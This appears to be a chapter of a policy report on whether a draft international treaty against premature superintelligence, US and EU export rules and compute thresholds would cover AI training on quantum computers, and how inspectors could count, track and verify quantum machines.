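A new algorithm would matter most to the forecast. Even if no machine could yet run it, a paper would justify a large change in the forecast if it showed quantum training overtaking classical training near 10¹² parameters, with a running time of months or less. The analysis would have to cover an ordinary network with most of its weights in use and include the work of loading data and reading out results. The speedup would also have to survive a serious search for an equally fast classical method.

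The Department of Energy's 2028 target is a useful test of hardware progress, provided the machine corrects errors instead of discarding most of its runs. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a harder test, a 512-bit discrete logarithm problem that takes 208 logical qubits and about 4.8 million Toffoli gates per run. Classical computers can already solve this problem, but solving it on a quantum computer would use every component of the full attack on RSA-2048. Starling should be about large enough to try it. For data input, the sign of progress would be a working QRAM that needs no outside control during a query and has thousands of cells, compared with eight in the Zhejiang experiment.

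Spending by AI companies could also be a sign of progress, especially if a frontier developer bought quantum processors for training rather than for chemistry. It could be another sign if a group suddenly stopped publishing on quantum training, since a company that found a good algorithm might not publish it.

Other developments should make quantum training look less likely. If Starling and Apollo were delayed by several years, the earliest plausible date would be later too. A proof that no quantum algorithm can train ordinary networks with more than a quadratic speedup would be much stronger evidence, because no later improvement in qubit numbers or error rates could overturn it.

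## Would a treaty written for AI chips cover a quantum processor?

A treaty like the draft agreement would cover quantum training only in part. Training an AI system on a quantum processor would legally count as training, and the ban on superintelligence would apply to it. But the owner would not have to register the processor, because the hardware rules apply only to certain chips. The agreement also sets its training limits in FLOP, a unit with no clear quantum counterpart.

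Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) wrote the draft agreement as an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They present it as an illustration, call its numbers best guesses and say they are not experts in international law.

### How the limits fit together

The agreement sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
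|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Not allowed |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Not allowed |

The top limit is below what developers already used in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A second set of rules, on hardware, requires any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The hardware rules therefore back up the training limits, because undeclared chips are too slow for a large run. This reasoning would fail for a quantum processor with a good enough training algorithm, which could do a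 lot of training with very few operations.

### Clauses that apply to any hardware

In Article I, the broadest article, parties promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". The agreement defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and AI as any computational system that does tasks such as planning or learning. These terms don't depend on hardware, so training a superintelligence on a trapped-ion quantum processor would breach Article I.

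A breach is hard to prove before the system exists. Scher and colleagues therefore have the parties presume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. But the presumption depends on the FLOP count, so if a quantum run's counted FLOP stays under the limits, an accuser has to show what the developer was trying to build.

A training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods. This definition covers the proposal by Liu and colleagues, in which a quantum computer solves for the weights after many steps of gradient descent. It also covers training the adapter that Aizpurua and colleagues added to Llama 3.1, which would count as further training of an existing model.

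The definition is less clear for systems without an ordinary neural network. Scher and colleagues say that parameters specify how information moves through a neural network. The adjustable angles in a variational circuit probably count as parameters, since researchers often call these circuits quantum neural networks, but a simple classifier produced by quantum oracle sketching might not meet the definition.

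The agreement also defines "AI hardware" broadly, to include all computer hardware for training and running AIs. A quantum processor that trains a model would be AI hardware, and this classification matters mainly for enforcement. Under Article XI, the executive council (initially the United States and China) can make a violator give up its AI hardware. Article XII allows military action to destroy such hardware as a last resort. The duty to declare equipment, however, applies only to AI chips, so parties could have the authority to destroy a quantum processor that its owner never had to report.

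### The research clause

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. One category is research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". Most proposals for quantum training fall outside that category because they still adjust weights to reduce a loss, which is machine learning.

A better fit is the category for training methods that would greatly increase a general-purpose system's capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". A quantum algorithm with a large enough speedup would do that. The agreement's technical body could then monitor or ban research on the algorithm, and a ban would also forbid publishing and teaching it. Another category covers training methods designed specifically to evade the FLOP limits, but using it would require evidence of the designers' intent.

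Building better quantum computers would probably remain legal. The categories for hardware research concern AI chips and their components, and Article VIII expressly permits research for applications such as drug discovery and materials science, which are among the main uses quantum computing companies plan for. Companies could therefore openly build machines capable of quantum training, even though the agreement would restrict development of the algorithm it still lacks.

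The parties could change that without rewriting the article, because its list of categories is not exhaustive and its general test includes research that would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might need to add, for example, research into classical consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently.

### Clauses that apply only to chips

The agreement's registers and routine inspections depend on three linked definitions. An advanced computer chip is an integrated circuit made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. An AI chip is an advanced computer chip designed mainly for AI. A covered chip cluster is a group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s.

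Most quantum processors are not advanced computer chips. Trapped ions and neutral atoms are not circuits. Superconducting qubits are circuits, but each one is a large fraction of a millimetre wide and does not require a 28-nanometre process to make. Silicon qubits, which Diraq is developing, are the closest to advanced chips because ordinary chip factories could make them with advanced processes.

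Even a silicon quantum processor would normally be an advanced chip but not an AI chip. Parties could trade it freely among themselves and would need approval only to sell it to countries outside the agreement. Two quantum computers with the same abilities could therefore face different rules if their makers built them differently.

The next obstacle is the unit of capacity. Scher and colleagues measure each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

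TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bits per number

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. An H100 does 495 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

A quantum processor has no obvious figure to enter in this formula. One option is to count the multiplications it could do. At the 100 multiplications a second estimated earlier for a future superconducting machine, it would take about 5 trillion such machines to equal one H100, or 47 billion of the much larger hypothetical computers in the study by Hoefler and colleagues. By this measure, no planned quantum computer would come near the limit of 16 H100s, even if a training algorithm made it faster than all 16.

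Production monitoring has a similar gap. Scher and colleagues suggest first monitoring high-bandwidth memory, the main logic chips and the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. The quantum part of a trapped-ion or neutral-atom computer needs none of these. But the parties would still have to define "relevant hardware" in an annex, and they could include quantum components there.

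### Hardware that someone could repurpose

Scher and colleagues' definition of AI chips covers a gaming GPU that someone uses for training but not an ion-trap quantum processor. They write that the term may include hardware that was not designed for AI but "can be effectively repurposed". That might seem to include quantum processors, but the next sentence makes AI chips a subset of advanced computer chips.

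The narrow reading seems stronger, because the subset rule is explicit while the sentence on repurposing uses the weaker word "may". A lawyer could still argue for a broader reading. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the usual rules of interpretation, a treaty's words have their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. This treaty's purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which favours including any hardware that could help.

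Even the broad reading would leave out today's quantum computers, because nobody can use them effectively to train AI. That could change as soon as someone found a practical algorithm. If a company kept the algorithm secret, inspectors would not know that its processor now counted as an AI chip.

In their notes, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They want parties to monitor any chips that exceed the capacity limit and could be configured for AI. This rule helps with ambiguous classical chips, but it works only if the hardware consists of chips whose capacity can be measured in H100-equivalents.

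### Does any version mention quantum computers?

The draft agreement, its notes and its appendices never mention quantum computing. Neither does MIRI's *Summary* from May 2026, which also omits the clause on paradigms beyond machine learning. A closely related treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines chips and training runs as the draft agreement does, but its article on training has no list of approved techniques.

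Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a later version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in conference proceedings in July 2026. In the abstract, they describe the same combination of FLOP thresholds and chip tracking, and warn that new development methods could make the agreement less effective.

Other work on governing AI hardware has the same gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies hardware measures for checking compliance with AI regulations and treaties. It lists quantum, optical and brain-inspired computers among the hardware it does not systematically address, and notes that researchers have done less work on governing quantum and optical computers.

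Scher and colleagues worry that a treaty banning only machine learning would encourage developers to find another approach that technically escapes the definitions. They expect that if an approach emerged that depended less on AI chips, the agreement would need an update and would become much harder to enforce.

### Why FLOP limits don't work for quantum computers

The draft agreement counts FLOP in two ways and uses the higher figure, so a developer can't get under a limit by changing the number format. One figure is the total number of operations in the format the chip used, and the other is the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, a run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations is equivalent to 5 × 10²³ 16-bit operations, so the agreement uses the original total of 10²⁴. A run of 10²⁴ 32-bit operations is equivalent to 2 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations,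 so the agreement uses the converted figure.

Operations in different classical formats can be converted to a common unit because the conversion rate between them is roughly fixed. Quantum operations have no fixed rate, since the number of classical steps each one replaces depends on the length of the run. With a quadratic speedup, a quantum run of a million steps replaces a trillion classical steps, so each quantum step replaces a million classical ones. In a run of a billion steps, each replaces a billion.

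The simplest approach would be to count each quantum gate as one operation. A training run of 10¹⁸ gates would then be 10,000 times below the reporting threshold, even though with a quadratic speedup it could do the work of 10³⁶ classical steps.

Real runs would be much smaller than that. A quantum computer performing 100,000 protected operations a second, one after another, would complete about 3 × 10¹² in a year, or about one three-billionth of the reporting threshold. With the cubic speedup considered earlier, it could do the work of a 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP classical run with about 1.8 × 10¹¹ T gates. The developer would not have to report the quantum run, although the classical run would be six times the maximum.

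Counting gates can also greatly overstate the size of a run. The next table applies several counting methods to the example from the crossover estimates, 100 training steps on a trillion-parameter model. The quantum rows leave out the classical gradient calculation.

| What is counted | Total | Result under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP for ordinary training on classical chips | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | No report |
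| T gates, with the solver and readout in Wolf and colleagues | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | Not allowed |
| T gates, with a better solver and the best possible readout | 6 × 10¹⁵ | No report |
| The same gates, converted to multiplications at 1,000 gates each | 6 × 10¹² | No report |
| FLOP to simulate those gates classically, one amplitude at a time | About 10⁵⁵ | Not allowed |

Both quantum methods do the same training, but the less efficient one would break the agreement, while the more efficient one would not need to be reported. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the quantum computer returns far fewer weights than ordinary training does.

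An "equivalent" based on what a classical computer would need to simulate the quantum one would depend on the best classical method known at the time. IBM and the University of Chicago's July 2026 circuit had 70 logical qubits and about 2,900 gates. Updating all 2⁷⁰ amplitudes for every gate would take at least 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would be over the limit if the circuit had been a training run. Within weeks, Manabe and colleagues found a simulation method that would need only about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 50,000 times fewer, assuming its H100s ran at the speed they sustain in training.

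The classical FLOP needed to train an equally capable model would be a more relevant measure, but to apply it, inspectors would have to know what the finished model could do. Scher and colleagues chose FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. The amount of classical FLOP needed would also change whenever classical training methods improved.

The parties would also have to decide whether to count physical operations or protected ones. A superconducting machine with 10,000 logical qubits of size 25 would have about 12.5 million physical qubits. If each took part in one physical operation every microsecond, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁰ a year. That is more than 100 million times the number of protected operations the machine would perform in a year if it did them one at a time.

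If the count were too low, the developer would not have to report the run, wait for inspectors or use approved techniques, and the presumption that it was trying to build superintelligence would not apply.

### The classical part of a quantum training system

These gaps matter less for the quantum training methods proposed so far, because classical chips still do much of the computation. In the two Multiverse experiments, classical chips did all the training, so the ordinary FLOP count covers all of it.

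The proposal by Liu and colleagues would move more work to the quantum computer. But in the version that Wolf and colleagues analysed, a classical computer still has to calculate one full gradient for every 100 training steps. The classical computer therefore does at least 1% of the FLOP that ordinary training would take.

The draft agreement's reporting threshold also happens to be 1% of its upper limit. If a quantum-assisted run did more work than the upper limit allows, its classical share alone would exceed 10²² FLOP, so the developer would have to report it. Inspectors could then refuse permission because the method was not on the approved list. Matching a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁴ FLOP on classical chips. That would require about 320 H100s for 90 days, 20 times the size of the largest cluster that can stay undeclared.

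A different algorithm could remove this safeguard. If each quantum calculation covered 1,000 training steps, the classical share could fall to 0.1%. If the quantum computer could generate its equations from a compact rule, the gradient calculation might be unnecessary.

Error correction also needs classical hardware. Lavasani and colleagues ran their fast neural-network decoders for Helios on an H100. If every logical qubit needed its own H100, a quantum computer with 17 logical qubits would include a covered chip cluster. But one H100 could perhaps serve several logical qubits, and a manufacturer could replace the GPUs with chips that only decode errors, which would probably not be AI chips.

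A large QRAM with external controls would be harder to keep out of the register. By the earlier estimate, controlling 10 trillion memory cells would take about as many simple processors as there are arithmetic cores in 600,000 H100s. The processors would count as AI chips only if they could be used for AI, but an installation that size would be easy to notice.

Declaring the classical part would not automatically bring the quantum processor under inspection. Owners have to list the connections of the AI chips in each covered cluster, which could reveal a direct link to a quantum computer. But a developer could calculate the gradients in a declared data centre and send the results to a quantum processor somewhere else. Only the decoding hardware has to be close to the quantum processor, to keep up with it.

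### How other rules would apply

Most other rules and proposals on AI computing also don't cover the quantum processor itself, but they differ in how they treat a model trained on one. The comparison includes three laws and the Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty that Belfield (2024) proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

| Rule or proposal | What it measures | Is a quantum processor inside? | Is a model trained on one inside? |
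|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | High-end AI chips for data centres | No | Only if its developer also used such chips |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP for the stricter tier | No, the rules apply to models and systems | Yes, and the European Commission can put it in the stricter tier |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | No, the rules apply to developers | Probably not, unless the classical part is large enough |
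| US export rule on AI chips, 2023 | TPP of digital chips | No | The rule does not cover models |

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries could export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that followed international safeguards. Belfield wants compute rules to leave out most non-AI hardware, and cites an estimate from Sastry and colleagues that state-of-the-art AI chips make up only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. A basic registry would need reports from just six companies. They include Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which also work on quantum computing but would report only their AI chips. IBM, Quantinuum and IonQ are not on the list. Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep depending on large amounts of computing power, and accepts that major algorithmic improvements would weaken his case.

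The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as a mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. A quantum gate changes amplitudes and involves no such numbers. Quantum arithmetic usually works on integers or fixed-point numbers, so it would not count either. On a literal reading, only the classical part of a quantum training run would count towards the Act's 10²⁵ threshold.

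But the European Commission can also put a model in the stricter tier because of its capabilities or reach, using criteria that include its number of parameters, benchmark results and number of users. Instead of FLOP, the Commission can consider the cost, duration or energy use of training, all of which it could estimate for a quantum computer. The EU can therefore cover an advanced quantum-trained model without deciding how many FLOP a quantum gate counts as.

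California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no such alternative. Its frontier-model rules apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, counting later fine-tuning. A quantum circuit can multiply integers, so some quantum operations might count. But the law does not specify whether multiplying numbers in superposition counts as one operation or as one for each combination of numbers. A single step on 87 qubits would exceed the threshold if each amplitude counted separately, but no realistic quantum run would come close if the whole superposition counted as one operation. A large developer might still have duties under the law because of its other models, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not trigger them if McCandlish's figures are right.

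The US export rule uses the same TPP formula as the draft agreement. The version the Commerce Department issued in October 2023 covers integrated circuits that have digital processing units and a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip's performance per unit of area is also high enough. An H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold. A quantum processor is not a digital processing unit and has no meaningful TPP, so this rule does not cover it. The United States controls exports of quantum computers under a separate rule based on qubit counts and error rates.

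## Could governments count, find and inspect quantum computers?

Governments could count the quantum computers that owners declare, and inspectors could learn a lot from the electronics that run them. Hidden quantum computers would be harder to find than hidden AI data centres, because today's machines draw little power, fit in a room and use parts from many countries. A machine large enough to help with AI training would be easier to notice, though it is unclear by how much.

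### The US thresholds

In September 2024 the United States began to require export licences for quantum computers with error rates at or below the limit for their size. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) lists the limits under the code 4A906. The error rate is the average for the controlled-NOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1.

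| Working physical qubits | Error limit |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | None, every machine needs a licence |

The limit rises with size because a bigger machine can tolerate more errors and still correct them. The Bureau says the tolerable rate levels off at about 1% near 2,000 qubits, and from that size on the rule sets no error limit. Base's *ECCN 4A906*, an unofficial copy of the control list, still had the same brackets in late October 2026.

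The next table applies the brackets to four current machines. For Willow, it uses the two averages that Google published for chips with different two-qubit gates.

| Machine | Physical qubits | Two-qubit error | Limit for that size | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 0.08% | 0.01% | No |
| Google Willow | 105 | 0.14% or 0.33% | 0.1% | No |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% | Probably not |
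| Harvard system | 448 | About 0.5% | 0.3% | No |

None of the four clearly needs a licence on these figures. IBM Boston is close enough that the answer could depend on how IBM averages its errors. Helios has the lowest error rate of the four and the most reliable logical qubit, but the error limit that triggers a licence is ten times lower for machines with fewer than 100 qubits than for slightly larger ones. With two more ions, Helios would need a licence. IBM's new 520-qubit version of Nighthawk probably does need one, because the rule covers machines of that size even with errors as high as 0.4%.

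### What the thresholds miss

The rule counts physical qubits and expressly excludes logical ones, so it doesn't measure how efficiently a machine corrects errors. The estimates of how many physical qubits it takes to break RSA-2048 range from 22,593 to nearly a million, and the rule puts machines of all these sizes in the same bracket.

It also leaves out speed. Willow performs about 66,000 times as many operations per second on physical qubits as Helios does. A computation that took Willow a day would take Helios about 180 years, if both could finish it.

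Some of the definitions are open to dispute. A qubit is "working" if it performs according to the system's specifications, which the maker usually writes. The Bureau notes that a photonic computer, which uses particles of light, may contain no permanent qubits, because it generates them during the computation and then discards them. An inspector could not count them by looking at the hardware. The rule also excludes annealers, which search for low-energy states instead of running gates. The Canadian company D-Wave sells annealers with more than 4,000 qubits.

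These gaps matter less for training than they might seem. The trillion-parameter example from the crossover estimates needs at least 130 logical qubits. Even at 16 physical qubits per logical qubit, the most compact ratio in the recent code-breaking estimates, it would need 2,080 physical qubits, just past the size at which every machine needs a licence. The brackets are therefore enough to identify the gate-based machines that matter, but they don't measure how much training a machine could do.

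An export rule doesn't produce a register of quantum computers either, because a company that builds one and uses it in its own country needs no licence. The rule does create records about people. Organisations in the United States can give specialists from China and other restricted countries access to controlled quantum technology without individual licences, but they must report that access every year. The Bureau explains that the industry depends on these specialists, since more than half of US degrees in the field go to temporary residents.

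### Allied controls and China

The United States usually approves exports of these machines to close allies and refuses them to China, Russia and other countries of concern. Countries with equivalent rules can receive them without individual licences.

States normally agree on common export rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members set lists of military and dual-use goods by consensus. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) cites reports that Russia had blocked the addition of new technologies to those lists. Governments with similar aims therefore agreed on controls outside the arrangement. Groenewegen-Lau's *Europe must end its quantum technology research with China* reports that Spain, France and the UK had declared quantum computer components dual-use by 2024. The Quantum Insider's *Switzerland Expands Export Controls to Include Quantum Technologies*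 (2025) reported a similar Swiss plan. The EU added quantum computers to its common list in 2025, in a new series of EU-only entries. Its November 2026 update mostly concerns semiconductors but also covers the masks used to make cryogenic control chips.

Western governments increasingly use these controls to shape the quantum industry as well as to restrict sensitive technology, according to an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies described in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026). A treaty that asked the same governments to share details of their machines with China would conflict with that industrial aim.

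China is the main target of the controls and has responded by building its own supply chain. In May 2024 the United States put the major Chinese quantum organisations on its Entity List, which restricts their purchases of US goods. RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain* (2025) found that US controls disrupted Chinese work but also pushed leading laboratories to develop replacements with domestic suppliers. *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (Kop, 2025) warns of the same effect and of Chinese countermeasures on critical minerals. It proposes an international agency for quantum technology and AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

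This separation makes quantum computers harder to count. Western governments can learn something about a Chinese machine from the parts China imports for it, but they learn less as China makes more of those parts itself.

### Following the parts

AI chips are fairly easy to track from the factory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Quantum computing has no equivalent to TSMC, because each type of machine needs different parts.

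| Type of machine | Specialised inputs | Examples of suppliers | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | Dilution refrigerators, helium-3, very quiet amplifiers, microwave control electronics | Bluefors (Finland), Maybell (US), Zhileng (China); Zurich Instruments (Switzerland), Qblox (Netherlands), Quantum Machines (Israel) | High for helium-3 and large refrigerators, lower for electronics |
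| Silicon | Refrigerators, purified silicon or germanium isotopes, cryogenic control chips | A few isotope enrichment plants | High for isotopes |
| Trapped ions | Ion traps, stable lasers, vacuum chambers, control electronics | Toptica (Germany) for lasers; developers often design their own traps | Low to moderate |
| Neutral atoms | Powerful lasers, devices that shape light, sensitive cameras, vacuum cells | Toptica; Hamamatsu (Japan) for cameras and light modulators | Low to moderate |

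The dilution refrigerator is the best candidate for tracking. It cools a processor to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero by letting helium-3 atoms pass from a concentrated liquid into a dilute one, a process that absorbs heat. Few companies make large dilution refrigerators, and the US rule requires licences for the more powerful ones, which the Bureau associates with bigger quantum computers. But a photograph published by RUSI shows workers assembling a dilution refrigerator at Zhileng's workshop in Hefei, so a Western register would not cover all such refrigerators.

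Helium-3 is even scarcer. Nearly all of it comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that governments keep for nuclear weapons and that some reactors produce. A refrigerator typically holds tens of litres of the gas. Governments already control most of the supply, so they could record where it goes. But the refrigerator recirculates the gas, so a machine that already has its supply needs no regular deliveries that might reveal it.

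The Bureau notes that suppliers normally export isotopes for silicon qubits with certificates stating their isotopic composition, which would let a customs officer check a shipment against the legal limit.

Ion and atom machines are harder to track because they don't need dilution refrigerators, and their lasers, cameras and vacuum parts have many other uses in laboratories and factories. More generally, Groenewegen-Lau thinks much quantum equipment is too widely used to be controlled through dual-use lists.

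Goldstuck's *Quantum industry faces cross-border puzzle* reports a survey of 160 quantum companies, 90% of which relied on foreign suppliers. Together, they named suppliers in 36 countries. Many parts therefore cross a border, where customs can record them, but no single country or company sees most of the trade. Goldstuck also notes that relatively few manufacturers can supply the most precise components, so inspectors might do better to track those manufacturers than to try to watch the whole supply chain.

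### Power and space

Large AI data centres can be detected by the electricity they use and the heat they release. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The 10,000 H100s in the first worked example would draw about 14 megawatts, and the largest known AI data centre would draw close to a gigawatt.

A superconducting quantum computer of today's size draws roughly 25 kilowatts, mostly for cooling and electronics. That is about as much power as 16 H100s use, and 16 H100s is the largest cluster an owner could leave undeclared under the draft agreement. An electricity company would not notice the extra load in a university or an office block.

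Future machines should be easier to detect because they will probably use more power. Current hardware draws 25 kilowatts for about 100 qubits, or some 250 watts per qubit, so a million-qubit machine built the same way would need 250 megawatts. Developers plan to use much less power per qubit. If they reached 10 watts, a million qubits would draw 10 megawatts, still comparable to the cluster of 10,000 H100s. But at that rate a machine with 22,593 qubits would draw only about 230 kilowatts, as much as 160 H100s. These figures are rough because nobody has built either machine.

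Scher and colleagues would find undeclared AI chips by combining power monitoring with supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites). All of these except power monitoring would work about as well for quantum computers. The industry's small size would make a big project easier to detect, because it would have to hire from a limited pool of specialists.

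### Using a quantum computer from a distance

A developer can use a quantum computer without owning one. IBM, Quantinuum, Amazon and others sell access through the cloud, where a customer sends in a circuit and gets back the measurement results. A register of the machines' owners therefore wouldn't show who used them.

The United States has just closed a similar gap for AI chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a new rule requires a licence to send controlled AI chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the rule took effect on November 19 and lists the categories it covers, which include AI chips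 and computers that contain them but not the quantum computers in 4A906.

It is less clear how the older export controls treat remote quantum computing. National Law Review's *Quantum Computing Is Here* (2026) advises companies to check whether their cloud-based quantum services create risks of cross-border transfer.

Cloud access could make oversight easier. Operators have a record of each customer's account, circuits and running time, and few operators have large machines. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme for AI in which developers notify a government before a large training run, and computing providers confirm the notification before they grant access. Quantum cloud companies could do the same with little change to their business. The scheme would not help with a government or company that built a machine for its own use.

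### What inspectors could measure

The draft agreement relies on measuring power, heat and network traffic, and on rerunning declared workloads, to check how owners use their AI chips. Some of these methods apply to quantum computers better than others.

| Method | What it shows for AI chips | What it would show for a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | Whether the chips are busy, and something about the type of work | Whether the machine is switched on |
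| Outside network traffic | Large transfers of data or weights | Large data inputs, but hardly anything about outputs |
| Internal traffic | Whether many chips are training one model together | Whether error correction is running, and on how many qubits |
| Rerunning a workload | Whether the saved results match | Whether the results have the same statistical pattern |

A refrigerator runs day and night whether the processor is busy or idle, because warming it up and cooling it again takes days. Its power use therefore reveals very little about the computation.

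Outside traffic is no more helpful, because a quantum computer outputs so little data. In the best version of the trillion-parameter example, a million runs of 130 qubits would produce 130 million bits, or about 16 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. Loading a large dataset would be easier to notice, since the 10 trillion training tokens take up 21 terabytes.

Traffic inside the machine is more informative. Error correction produces a constant stream of check results, roughly one for every two physical qubits in each cycle. A machine with a million physical qubits and a one-microsecond cycle would produce about 500 billion bits a second. An inspector who measured the stream could estimate how many qubits the machine was protecting and for how long, but not what it was calculating.

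Rerunning is the hardest method to transfer to quantum computers. With AI chips, a developer can save the weights at intervals during training, and inspectors can rerun one stretch from the saved weights with the same data and check that they get nearly the same numbers. Nobody can save a quantum computation partway through in this way, so inspectors would have to start from the beginning, and their results would differ from the original ones even if the developer had been honest.

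Inspectors could still compare frequencies. Suppose one result came up in 1% of a million declared runs. If inspectors repeated the circuit 10,000 times, they should see that result 100 times, give or take 10. A count of 200 would be strong evidence that the declared circuit was not the one that ran. The check takes only 1% of the original work, but the inspectors need a quantum computer they trust.

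This fails when there are too many possible results. IBM and the University of Chicago's July circuit had 2⁷⁰, so a second experiment would almost certainly repeat none of the results from the first. Inspectors would have to calculate the probability of each result, as Manabe and colleagues did, but no classical computer could do that for a somewhat larger circuit of the same kind.

Inspectors could also run their own test circuits. Clifford circuits, whose answers they could check on a classical computer, would show how many qubits a machine has and how often it makes errors. But an owner who wanted to stay below a threshold could add errors on purpose, so the tests would establish only a machine's minimum capability.

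### Checking a quantum computer with a classical one

In 2018 Urmila Mahadev found a way to verify any quantum computation using only a classical computer. Her method assumes that learning with errors, a cryptographic problem, is too hard even for a quantum computer to solve.

It uses a function in which each output comes from two inputs, one beginning with 0 and the other with 1. Suppose the inputs 011 and 101 both give the output 6. Anyone can calculate the output from an input, but only the inspector, who holds a secret key, can work backwards from 6 to both inputs.

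The inspector sends the function to the quantum computer, which applies it to a superposition of inputs. The first bit of each input is the qubit that the inspector wants to check. The machine measures the output and reports it. If the output is 6, the machine is left with a superposition of 011 and 101, with the same amplitudes the qubit had for 0 and 1. Reporting the 6 commits the operator to that state, even though the operator doesn't know both of the inputs in it.

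The inspector now chooses one of two requests at random. In the first, the operator has to measure the inputs and return the result, which must be 011 or 101. In the second, the operator has to apply a Hadamard gate to every qubit and then measure them. The outcome of the second looks random to the operator, but the inspector can use the key to decode it into the result that measuring the original qubit would have given. To invent convincing answers to both requests, a dishonest operator would need information about both inputs at once, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. For qubits that the inspector needs to read as a plain 0 or 1, the inspector uses a second kind of function that has only one input for each output. The operator can't tell which kind is in use.

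To check a whole computation, the inspector has the machine prepare a state that contains every step, then uses these measurements to test whether each step follows from the one before.

This method is far beyond current hardware. In the basic version, the state needs at least one extra qubit for every gate. A single run of the training example with the improved solver has about 6 × 10⁹ T gates, so it would need billions of logical qubits, plus many more to apply the function to each of them. Later methods require much less work. In 2022 Jiayu Zhang described one in which the total work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation, although the cryptography still multiplies that work by a large factor. Experimenters have run related tests on a trapped-ion computer with about ten qubits, but a classical computer can easily break the cryptography at that size.

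Mahadev's method can prove that a machine ran a declared chemistry calculation correctly, but not that it spent the rest of the week idle. Inspectors would also need a reliable measure of the machine's capacity to check whether the verified work left much time for secret training.

### The control records

Inspectors could most practically monitor a quantum computer through the classical equipment that controls it. Every gate begins as an instruction to send a microwave or laser pulse to particular qubits at a particular time. With a complete record of those instructions, an inspector could reconstruct the whole circuit, which is more than they could learn about a GPU's computation from a power meter.

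An inspector could use such a record to count the qubits in use, the gates and the runs. On a fault-tolerant machine, the record would also show how many helper states the computation used up, which gives the number of T gates. Storage would be manageable because repeated runs use the same circuit. At ten bytes per gate, the six billion T gates in one run of the improved solver would take about 60 gigabytes, though recording every physical pulse would take far more.

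Some kinds of training would be easy to recognise. Training a variational circuit by the parameter-shift rule, for example, would leave a long series of nearly identical circuits in the control records, each with one angle shifted. The method of Liu and colleagues would be harder to recognise, because it solves linear equations, as some engineering calculations do. The inspector would have to ask where the coefficients came from. If they described the gradient of a neural network, a classical computer must have calculated it, and that computer would have records too. Cryptographic methods can hide a computation from the machine's operator, so the control records would not always reveal its purpose.

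An operator could also falsify the records. Independent monitors on the cables into the refrigerator, or on the laser controls of an ion machine, would make this harder. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes similar devices that measure an AI chip's power or communication and report any tampering. Inspectors could then compare the recorded pulses with the error-check results, since the two should agree on which qubits interacted and when. Faking both consistently would take considerable effort, especially if the inspectors chose some of the circuits.

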